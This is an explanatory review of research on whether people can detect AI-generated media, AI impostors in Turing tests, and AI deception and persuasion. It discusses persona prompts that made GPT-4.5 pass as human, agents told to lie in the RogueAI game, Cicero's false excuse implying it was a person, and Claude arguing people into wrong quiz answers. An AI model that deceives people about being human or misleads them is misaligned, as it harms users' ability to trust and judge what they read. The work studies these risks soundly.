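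About two-thirds of the images that players saw were AI-made, so answering "AI" every time would have scored 67.5%, which is higher than the average player's score. This makes a coin flip the wrong baseline. Players caught 63% of the AI images and, judging from the totals, recognised about 60% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The three images that fooled the most people were all real photographs. One showed American troops in Afghanistan with a helicopter whose blades had been frozen by the shutter, and only 12.6% of players judged it real.

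*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used a deliberately hard test. Pavão took captions from real photographs of men and women, gave each one to the image generator Midjourney several times, and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 images, 165 people averaged 54% accuracy. Pavão reasonably argues that people who post AI images also pick their best ones, but a test of the hardest cases can't support a claim as broad as the paper's title.

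The Detect Fakes website, run by researchers at Northwestern University, provides evidence of how much hand-picking images affects accuracy. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 AI images that the researchers had chosen from more than 3,000. Visitors identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones. The researchers then took the prompts for 39 of the chosen images and generated 482 new images without selecting among them. The chosen images were harder to spot than 84% of the new ones. Hand-picking lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points for Midjourney and 19 for Adobe's Firefly.

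Even a fairly recent test can be much easier, depending on the pictures. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people in an open web experiment that gave no feedback after the practice images. The AI-generated portraits came from two popular systems as they were in July 2025.

The lowest sensitivity comes from a study that tried to imitate ordinary browsing. For *As Good as a Coin Toss*, researchers gave 1,276 members of a paid panel images, audio and video in a format resembling an online news feed, and avoided features such as instant feedback and a stated share of fakes. Participants recognised 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones. The values of d′ and c in this table follow from each study's pooled rates:

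| Test | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio game, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Audio game, 2026 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Microsoft's Real or Not | 63% | about 60% | about 0.6 | about 0 |
| Pavão's test | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.19 | +0.05 |
| Detect Fakes | 76% | 74% | 1.35 | −0.03 |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | 38.8% | 64.6% | 0.09 | +0.33 |

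Panel members leaned strongly towards "real", and participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) tended to assume that a person had made the social media posts they judged. Players in the 2026 audio game leaned towards "fake". A game about fakes may well make people more suspicious than a news feed does, but these studies also differ in their items, participants and feedback, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

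Text is harder to compare because the best-known public quiz publishes only total scores. In the text edition of Lancaster University's Bot or Not?, each player reads 15 positive hotel reviews drawn at random from a bank of 400 and learns the score only at the end. *Text editions*, from Lancaster University, gives an average of 64.8% for 7,066 scores by July 2026. The average was 60.7% for 589 scores in February, before a feature in *The Guardian* brought in thousands of new players, so the rise probably reflects a change in who was playing rather than an improvement in the public's skill.

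Differences between individual scores on such a short quiz are mostly luck. If every player had the same 64.8% chance of getting each review right, the scores would have a variance of about 3.4, which is roughly two-thirds of the actual variance of 5.0. Lancaster's researchers rightly warn against using a person's score as a diagnosis.

They also found a flaw in their original scoring. Until May 2025, players earned one point for a correct "definitely" and half a point for a correct "maybe", with no penalty for being wrong. Someone who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* points for "definitely" and *p*/2 for "maybe", so "definitely" has the higher expected score even for a wild guess. The new version scores only the choice between human and AI, and players report their confidence separately.

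These results look better than those in a systematic review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) found that accuracy was mostly close to chance. Only eight of 34 estimates were statistically above 50%: all three for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

However, the review's method makes it hard for a small study to show that people did better than chance. Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of people, ignoring how many items each person judged. Several of the text studies had eight or fewer judges. With eight judges and 75% accuracy, this method gives a range of about 41% to 93%, which includes 50%. The range would be the same if each judge had assessed a hundred texts. The review is good evidence that people make many mistakes, but it doesn't show that they are guessing.

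### When people work it out together

Outside a game, people can ask others what they think. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether images and videos are AI-made. Some members post items whose origin they already know, as a challenge. They send the answer privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours with a score summarizing commenters' opinions.

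Elmas had both an answer and a community score for 285 of these posts. The community was right on 72.3% of them. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items. This gives a d′ of 1.27 and a c of −0.20, which is a clear bias towards answering "AI". On a smaller set of posts, individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time.

Elmas suggests that discussion helps, noting that players of Microsoft's quiz, who judged alone, scored only 62%. That comparison is weak because the two groups saw different items. The gap between comment and community scores within the forum is better evidence, but it's small. Members may also have copied earlier comments instead of reasoning for themselves. The 72.3% is a share of posts, so like the majority vote in a citizen science project, it doesn't show how many people each fake fooled.

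Discussion may help most when one member finds out where an item came from. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned checking a source, for example with a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions included such evidence. Some increase is inevitable because a summary covers many comments, yet references to visual details were no more common in summaries than in comments. Most of these summaries concerned items whose origin the poster didn't know. Challenge posts discourage looking up the answer, so they may understate what a group can do when it is free to search.

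The forum is also a better example of growing suspicion than the audio game. Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. Its odds of catching an AI item rose by about 14% a month, although that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. When false alarms and hits rise together, the most likely explanation is a change in bias. Elmas notes that the mix of posts could also have changed.

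### From catching fakes to being deceived

The share of fakes that players miss is the part of a detection score closest to deception, because those players believed an AI-made item was real. Players in the 2026 audio game missed 29% of the fakes, but that share depends on how suspicious they were. If they had kept the same sensitivity (d′) but leaned towards "real" as strongly as the participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, they would have missed about 45%. So d′ is a better guide than the hit rate to how people would do if they were less suspicious or fakes were rarer.

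Sensitivity can also change with attention. On the Detect Fakes site, Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long visitors could look at an image. Accuracy was 72% after one second and 77% after five, for both real and AI images, so d′ rose from 1.17 to about 1.48. With 20 seconds, accuracy on AI images reached 82%. Scrolling past a picture is closer to the one-second condition than to a game where players can study it for as long as they like.

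Most of these tests also remove information that people could use elsewhere. Someone who sees a suspicious picture online can check who posted it, read the comments or search for the original. A listener may know the supposed speaker's voice or recognise that the message makes no sense. These clues could protect people who are poor at spotting visual flaws, but they could also mislead, for instance when a trusted friend shares the fake.

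Players who miss a fake do not necessarily believe what it appears to show. Some of the "AI" images in Microsoft's quiz were real photographs in which software had replaced a single object. A player who judged one of these to be real might have missed a trivial change to the background or a change to the main subject, and both count as the same error.

Players can also mistake a real item for a fake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these false alarms from missed fakes. A player who makes this mistake ends up with a false belief even though no AI output fooled them. Kamali and colleagues point out that a politician has already claimed that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated. A voter who believed that claim would count only as a false alarm and would not raise the share of fakes missed.

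## Can players tell when an AI is posing as a person or lying?

Players can question a chatbot, which they can't do with a photograph or a recording. This should help them, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret, because they depend on what players ask and what they expect of one another as well as on the AI system.

Players do badly at spotting an AI posing as a person and at catching one lying about something else, though the best evidence for this doesn't come from the biggest games.

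### What the 60% in *Human or Not?* meant

In *Human or Not?*, which used 2023 models that are long out of date, players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, with 60% accuracy against bots and 73% against people. Jannai and colleagues don't report what share of games involved bots, but it can be calculated from these figures. If the share is *b*, then 0.60*b* + 0.73(1 − *b*) = 0.68, so *b* = 0.05/0.13, or about 38%. Allowing for rounding, it could be anywhere from 31% to 46%. This conflicts with a remark in their discussion that players knew they were facing AI "at least half the time", though that may just be a loose description.

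Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% score with a forecast by the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he predicted that within about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying a machine after five minutes of questioning. But the score depends on the share of bots in the game. With few enough bots, the same players would have scored above 70%, and Turing's forecast would have looked wrong.

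Some players imitated bots for fun, which affected both the 60% and the 73%, because anyone who knew about the imitation had a reason to take a robotic partner for a person. Even when bots used phrases such as "As an AI language model", players recognised them only 67.9% of the time. Players also often took nonsensical replies for a human's joke. These bots passed because players expected each other to joke or imitate bots, and they would probably fool far fewer people where nobody was pretending to be a bot.

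The players who used such phrases themselves were slightly better than average at telling bots from people, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.98 compared with 0.87. They caught only 54.6% of bots but recognised 80.5% of people. They leaned more towards answering "human", perhaps because they assumed that others were using the same trick.

The game also had no baseline, such as a bot so poor that any attentive player should catch it. The real bots passed in 40% of games. If players had caught the poor bot 95% of the time, most of those passes would reflect how convincing the real bots were. If they had caught it only 65% of the time, careless guessing could explain most of the passes. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* raises this objection and adds that players had to spend part of their two minutes proving that they were human themselves.

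### When players learn to expect a bot

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* describes turingtest.live, a public game from 2023 that fixed some of these problems. One player, the interrogator, questioned a witness for up to five minutes. The witness, either a person or an AI system, tried to seem human. As baselines, the researchers used the human witnesses, whom interrogators judged to be human in 66% of games, and ELIZA, a template-based chatbot from the 1960s, which passed as human in 22%.

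ELIZA's 22% success rate was higher than that of any version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and of several versions of GPT-4. Some of its success may have come from inattentive players, but some interrogators said it seemed "too bad" to be a current AI because it didn't write the way they expected a chatbot to. The success rate of even a deliberately poor bot therefore doesn't measure inattention alone.

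1,979 people played 6,845 games. Often nobody else was online, and after about 45 seconds the website gave the player an AI partner. Feedback from players suggested that those who met several AI systems in a row came to expect another one. The researchers therefore removed 2,104 games, almost a third, in which the interrogator had faced an AI system in each of their previous three games. They also removed 11 games in which the players knew each other.

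Removing these games reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Of the 4,730 remaining games, only 793 had a human witness, so an interrogator who always answered "AI" would have been right 83% of the time. Interrogators did tend to answer "AI", which helps explain why they recognised only 66% of real people. The removal also changed whose answers counted, because it could affect only people who kept playing, and 47% of participants played just one game.

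The website favoured AI witnesses that had already fooled more interrogators. The researchers had created 45 witnesses by combining models with different written instructions (prompts) and randomness settings. Before each AI game, a program drew a random number for every witness from a range centred on its success so far, and the witness with the highest number played. The program gave more weight to verdicts that interrogators were confident about. Suppose it had instead weighted all verdicts equally, and one witness had fooled 10 of 20 interrogators while another had fooled 5 of 20. The weaker witness would then get only about one of the next twenty games split between the two.

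Giving more games to the AI witnesses that do well is an efficient way to find the most deceptive prompt. The most successful witness, called Dragon, used GPT-4 and played a sassy young person with bad spelling. It appeared in 855 games and passed as human in 49.7% of them. The least successful GPT-4 witness appeared in only 18. An average over all the AI games would therefore mostly reflect the best impostors. The low scores are also less reliable than the high ones, and probably too low, because a witness that was unlucky in its first few games got few further games to raise its score.

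Much of Dragon's apparent lead over the other witnesses may have come from facing beginners. Another GPT-4 witness, November, passed in 31% of its 446 games, 19 percentage points less than Dragon. But 709 of Dragon's 855 games were the interrogator's first, compared with 87 of November's. In first games alone, Dragon passed 51% of the time and November 43%. November had so few first games that the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

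The researchers also tried one of the prompts from *Human or Not?* with GPT-4. It passed in only 21% of 43 games, while the bots in *Human or Not?* had passed in 40%. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval, about 11% to 35%, is still below 40%. Longer conversations and more suspicious players may explain the difference, or the prompt may have been worse than the original game's average. Either way, a bot's pass rate in one game can be a poor guide to its pass rate in another.

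Interrogators could tell Dragon from real people to some extent, since they judged Dragon to be human 49.7% of the time and real people 66% of the time, even though the 49.7% alone looks like the result of coin tossing. Under the signal detection model, interrogators with this ability would correctly pick the person about 62% of the time if they saw Dragon and a person side by side.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

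*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a more controlled test with one witness at a time, in which GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time. A pass rate like this is still ambiguous, because general suspicion can lower it and careless guessing can push it towards 50%.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, PNAS, May 2026) reported a stronger test, using the format Turing originally proposed. An interrogator questions two witnesses at once, knowing that exactly one is human, and then decides which. In this study, the two conversations appeared side by side on a split screen and lasted up to five minutes.

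Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, then recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who took part for course credit, and 158 people from the paid panel Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, and received no feedback between rounds. As interrogators, they met one AI witness from each of four groups.

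Some AI witnesses received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received a persona, a detailed description of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later study with 205 Prolific participants, each game lasted a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5, the newest model they tested. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human:

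| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
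| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human, over the real person, in 73% of games. General suspicion can't explain this, because every game has one bot and one person, and even a player who thinks everyone online is a bot has to pick one of them as the human.

Carelessness can't explain the 73% result either. Interrogators who guess at random pull every result towards 50%, which could make a weak bot look indistinguishable from a person but could not raise its score above that. Interrogators also picked the person over ELIZA in 77% of the five-minute games, which shows that most of them were trying.

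Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they noticed a difference between the model and people but usually misread it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched people's idea of how a human chats better than the human witnesses did. If so, the result could change as people revise that idea.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was given the persona, but in only 36% when it wasn't. Jones and Bergen picked this persona and these models because these had done best in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models. The 73% therefore describes a model with carefully chosen instructions, like those a determined fraudster might write, rather than an ordinary chatbot. The human witnesses had no comparable coaching, and the researchers acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they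 too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

The two groups of participants also got different results, which a single combined percentage would hide. Llama beat the human witness in 65% of games on Prolific but only 45% among undergraduates, a gap too large to blame on chance. Students could test whether a witness was a fellow student by asking about campus slang or lunch spots, while strangers on Prolific had no such shared knowledge to draw on. The students may also have been better interrogators, since they did better with almost every type of question.

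Both the model and the conversation length changed between the GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 results, so we can't tell from GPT-5's 59% whether it is a worse impostor than GPT-4.5 or whether longer conversations help people spot an AI. Only Llama and ELIZA appeared in both versions. On Prolific, Llama's share fell from 65% to 56%. Extra time might help a little, but a drop that size could also be chance.

In the three-party test, participants who knew that one of their two partners was a machine picked GPT-4.5 with this persona as the human 73% of the time, over a fellow participant. Most people who meet a bot online have no real person to compare it with and haven't been warned that they might meet one, so the share of people such a bot would fool on a dating site could be higher or lower.

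### Two AI systems, one with permission to lie

In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models", but the test covers only one lie, the model's claim to be human.

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested other lies during three days at an Italian-language science festival. Visitors at a shared computer played a detective questioning two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one scenario, one agent has sent an offensive message from a festival's email account and may lie about it, while the other has instructions to tell the truth. The player could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw the other's conversation. The player then chose which agent to shut off and learned whether the choice was right.

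Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The standard error is √(0.566 × 0.434 / 415), about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%. Players would get the same score on average if they worked out the answer in 13% of games and guessed in the rest. The confidence interval assumes that the games were independent. The researchers didn't record players' identities, so if some visitors played several times, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

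A player who chose wrong didn't necessarily believe a lie. The guilty agent was allowed to lie but didn't have to, so it may have said nothing false in some games. The honest agent could also look guilty. In a scenario about stolen bank passwords, the honest agent had suffered an embarrassing shutdown and would mention it only under pressure. A player who shut off that agent for seeming evasive may have been too suspicious of it rather than too trusting of the guilty one.

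To separate these errors, the game could ask players whether they believed each answer, and the researchers could check each answer against the facts of the scenario. They could also add a few games in which the guilty agent has an obviously false alibi. Like ELIZA in the Turing tests, these games would provide a baseline by showing how often players choose wrongly when the lie is easy to catch.

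Asking more questions didn't help, as players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the average. In games where players directly accused an agent, they were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% in other games. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. But the gap is just within the range expected by chance, and players may have made accusations when they were already confused.

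### Is it fair to compare players with the classifier?

Candussio and colleagues put most weight on comparing the players with a classifier, a small statistical model they built. The classifier picked out the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games, 19 percentage points more than the players. It used four features of each agent's answers: their length, and how often the agent used hedging words such as "perhaps", asked a question back, or used an ellipsis. The researchers conclude that the deceptive agent had a recognisable style that players failed to exploit.

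The style was real, but players had far less chance than the classifier to learn it. The researchers tested the classifier by cross-validation: they divided the games into five parts, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test. Its training never included the answers to the games it was tested on, so it did not reach 75.6% by memorising them. But each time it had trained on about 332 games with the correct answers attached, while a visitor playing for the first time had seen none.

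The researchers also chose the four features after comparing honest and deceptive answers across all the games, including those they later used for testing. With only four features, this probably raised the classifier's score very little. But it meant the classifier started with useful clues, whereas players had to guess which clues mattered.

A simpler rule, which needs no training, gives a fairer comparison. Choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games, only about 17 more games than the players got right. If the rule and the players made unrelated mistakes, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Even this rule relies on hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance that the liar would be briefer, and a player could just as reasonably expect a liar to talk too much. The average difference was also small, at 70.7 words per answer compared with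 75.1, and few people would notice it while reading.

A more noticeable clue was that the deceptive agent asked the detective 0.36 questions per answer, three times as many as the honest one. If these questions came at random, a player who asked each agent three questions and picked the one that asked more in return as the deceptive agent would be right about 70% of the time. So people could probably do much better with one sentence of advice. Researchers could easily test this by giving that advice to a random half of players.

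Frequent questions might not give away another AI system. GPT-4.1 may have asked more of them because of how the researchers worded its instructions. If so, the clue was a product of the setup, like the length of the silences that revealed which clips were fake in the 2021 audio collection. A player who learned to distrust questions would then be good at this game but no better at spotting lies elsewhere. The 19-point gap shows that the transcripts contained usable information. To show that people use it less well than software does, researchers would have to give both the same preparation, for example by letting players study a few dozen solved games and training the classifier on only those games.

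### Winning without deceiving anyone

Some evaluations have people play against AI systems that bluff and betray, and record who wins. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published report, describes a public version of So Long Sucker, a four-player game in which players form alliances and eventually have to break them. Each person faced three AI players. People won 88.4% of 605 completed games, compared with the 25% expected for a player of average skill. The report presents this as evidence that AI deception doesn't work on humans.

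The report's own data suggest another explanation. When an AI player captured pieces, it took them from another AI player 86% of the time and from the person 14% of the time. At the start of a game, two of its three opponents were AI players, so random attacks would have hit the person about a third of the time. The report acknowledges that the AI players weakened each other while the person waited, so someone could believe every false promise in this game and still win.

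The 605 games also came from 6,047 sessions, so nine in ten sessions were never finished. Almost everyone who left after taking at least one turn did so before anyone had been eliminated, which suggests that they weren't escaping certain defeat. This doesn't show how they would have done if they had stayed.

A win rate can also overstate how well an AI deceives or persuades. Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, beats most people at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate by message before each round of moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero wins by deceiving or persuading the other players, and concluded that it wins mainly through better tactics.

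The researchers asked people to mark messages as lies during play and to say which opponents they suspected of being an AI. They also recorded the moves players planned before negotiating. Suppose England asks Germany to move to Sweden, and Germany, which had planned to enter the North Sea, agrees. If Germany then moves to Sweden, the researchers count England's message as persuasive. If Germany attacks England in Norway instead, they count Germany's agreement as a broken commitment.

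When players mark their own lies and the messages they distrust, researchers can see which lies went unnoticed and which true messages aroused suspicion, a distinction that a final score doesn't show. Marking messages during play also means researchers don't have to rely on what players remember hours later, after they know who betrayed them. Cicero can't mark its own lies, but it chooses its intended moves before writing a message, so researchers can compare those plans with its messages and actual moves.

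A transcript alone shows only that an AI system said something false, not whether anyone believed it. *AI Deception* (2023) describes how Cicero, after its servers had been down for ten minutes, gave a human player a false excuse that implied it was a person with a girlfriend. The paper says this "may have helped" Cicero by increasing the player's trust, but it couldn't establish whether it did because nobody had recorded what the player believed. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people could reliably identify Cicero, and it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. The two accounts are compatible, because Cicero can tell some blatant lies and still deceive less than people do.

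The method has weaknesses. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment as deception even if the player broke it because the situation changed, with no intention to deceive. The persuasion measure has no control group, so it can't rule out that Germany would have moved to Sweden without England's message, perhaps after hearing from Russia. Asking players to look for lies probably makes them more alert to lies. The method is also slow, since about two dozen games took more than 200 hours of human play. A public game could ask less of players, perhaps a single tap on any message they doubt.

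### AI systems as stand-ins for players

Because human players are slow and expensive to recruit, some researchers have AI systems play both the deceiver and the deceived. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) ran 640 such games with eight language models. In each game, modeled on the video game Among Us, four crewmates carry out tasks while an impostor tries to eliminate them. The players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to remove. Impostors won 39.4% of the games.

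Impostors admitted their role, or admitted faking a task, in 31 games, and the AI crewmates pointed this out in only 8. In one of those 8, the impostor had begun its alibi with "As Dave the impostor". Most human players would surely catch a confession like that. An impostor's success against these crewmates therefore reflects their odd weaknesses as well as its own skill. Newer models may be more attentive, but they could have other weaknesses that people don't share.

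Players who used more persuasive phrases also won less often, with a correlation of −0.24. Players under suspicion may use more of these phrases because they have more to explain, so the correlation doesn't show that persuasion lowers a player's chance of winning.

In So Long Sucker, the model that did best against other AI systems did not do best against people. Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest games against other AI systems but only 3.7% of its games against people. Qwen3 32B won none of the longest games against AI systems but had the best record against people, at 9.4%. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed, and win rates don't measure deception.

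AI contests are more useful for questions about the models themselves. They can show that a model will lie when lying helps it, and which tactics it uses, so that researchers know what to test on people. They can also isolate the effect of one part of a system without recruiting human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times and varied how well some of them could communicate. Copies with the best form of communication gained only about 0.2 more supply centers, the territories that decide the game, than copies that sent random messages, and even that difference could be chance. Copies playing France gained 2.8 more than copies playing Russia. This was strong evidence that Cicero's strength did not depend on its messages.

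Before using AI judges to estimate how many people a lie would fool, researchers would have to compare them with people on the same material. RogueAI's 415 games would be a good place to start, because each has a transcript and a human verdict. An AI judge would need to be fooled in the same games as the players, because one that was also right 56.6% of the time but made unrelated mistakes would agree with them in only about 51% of games. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison for each new deceptive model, since a judge may react differently to a model whose writing resembles its own.

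## Can a game measure whether an AI changes people's minds?

A game can measure persuasion only by comparing people who talked to the AI with similar people who didn't. Counting mistakes works for deception, such as when a player believes a cloned voice is real. It doesn't work for a player who comes to support a sugar tax after ten minutes with a chatbot, because whether to support the tax has no right answer.

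### Measuring a change of mind

Take the sugar-tax game again, with chance deciding who discusses the tax and who discusses gardening, and with opinions marked from 0 to 100. The average effect of the tax discussion is:

effect = (average final opinion after discussing the tax) − (average final opinion after discussing gardening)

If the first group ends at 60 and the second at 52, the effect is 8 points. If both groups started at 48, a game that reported only the first group's 12-point rise would overstate the effect by half. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If half the players moved 10 points towards the tax and half moved 10 points away, the average effect would be zero.

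Asking players for their opinion before the chat makes the estimate more precise, because most of the spread in their final opinions was there before the chat began. The formula works without this first answer, since random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Adjusting for it multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between first and final answers. With 500 players in each group and opinions that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is about 1.6 points without the first answer and 0.95 with it, if *r* is 0.8. Matching that precision without the first answer would take nearly 1,400 players in each group. Subtracting the first answer from the final one is cruder, and it adds more noise than it removes when *r* is below 0.5.

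Asking players for their opinion before the argument may influence the answer they give after it. Someone who has marked 30 may stay near 30 to seem consistent, or move toward what they guess the researchers hope to see. A control group doesn't solve this, because its players also mark a number but then hear no argument to resist or go along with. A public game is well placed to check for the problem because extra players cost little. Researchers can ask only a random half of the players for an opening opinion, then see whether the argument's effect differs between the halves.

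### Liking an argument, agreeing with it and acting on it

Researchers call an AI persuasive based on any of four different results: people rate its message as convincing, state a different opinion right afterwards, still hold that opinion weeks later, or act on it.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they don't always match changes in belief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, participants explained why it had or hadn't persuaded them. Of those whose belief didn't fall, 11.2% still praised something about the AI, while 15.1% of those whose belief fell criticised it. Ratings are still somewhat informative, since people whose belief fell by more than 20 points criticised the AI much less often than those whose belief fell by less (6% against 22%). But people may praise the AI after the conversation because they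 changed their minds, so their praise may not show what persuaded them.

People's actions also don't always match their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments involved 14,779 people. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the second experiment, the conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

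The second experiment also compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised signatures by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. A game that recorded only opinions would therefore miss many of the people an AI had persuaded to act.

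Hackenburg and colleagues report no correlation between a conversation's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across the eight strategies (about −0.6 to 0.8). With so few data points, a fairly strong link is still possible. The different ranking of the information strategy is better evidence that the two outcomes work differently.

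### What a vote on LMArena records

The best-known public site for judging AI answers is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes feed a public leaderboard.

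*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's outputs are to typical users. That is true only if "persuasive" means "appealing". A visitor who wants a birthday poem or a spreadsheet formula has no opinion for the models to change. On a political question, a visitor may vote for the answer that matches their existing view, so the winner may be the answer that changed their mind least.

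LMArena doesn't ask visitors what they believe. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), each record holds the prompt, the two answers, the models' names and the vote, and voting is optional. LMArena describes the votes as subjective human preferences. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, also treats votes as preferences and warns that people may respond to an answer's presentation as well as its substance.

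An arena has part of what an experiment needs, because the platform, not the visitor, picks the models. But every visitor reads both answers, so the results can't show what effect one answer would have had alone or what people would have thought after reading neither. To measure persuasion, the platform would have to show each visitor only one answer, with some visitors getting an answer on an unrelated subject, and then ask all of them for their opinion.

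### A quiz in which the helper may be lying

Some persuasion tasks have right answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues built one around a quiz for their 2025 paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Other researchers often cite this experiment under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, one of the paper's joint first authors.

In February 2025, 1,242 people in the United States took part through the paid panel Prolific. Of these, 354 were randomly assigned to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions. Some were true-or-false trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer on a date two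 weeks away. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. Bonuses of £10 went to the 50 most successful persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. People who worked alone therefore had about twice the chance of a bonus (25 in 180, compared with 50 in 708). If they knew this and tried harder, the experiment slightly understates how much honest persuaders helped and overstates how much dishonest ones hurt.

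The table shows the share of questions that quiz takers got right:

| Partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. When people did the arguing, accuracy rose or fell by 7.8 points.

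Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers gave the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it. That figure overstates how often Claude deceived them. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so the 15.1-point drop in accuracy is the better measure.

That drop is larger than the 12.2-point gain, but this doesn't show that Claude was better at misleading people than at helping them, because it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If nobody moved away from Claude's advice, it spoiled about 22% of the answers that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2) and corrected about 41% of those that would have been wrong (12.2 out of 29.8).

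Claude's influence also faded during the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. The human persuaders' success didn't change during the quiz, but Claude's lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it at about four points by the tenth. A little over three-quarters of the decline came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers.

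A follow-up with 559 new participants used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and found a similar pattern, with a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5. It had no human persuaders, so it compared the model with those from the first experiment, who had faced different participants.

How often an AI changes people's minds depends heavily on the questions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 American undergraduates discuss five questions from science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's first answer, and 79% of students switched to its side. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a question on which each student was especially unsure, and average confidence in the first answer was only 21%.

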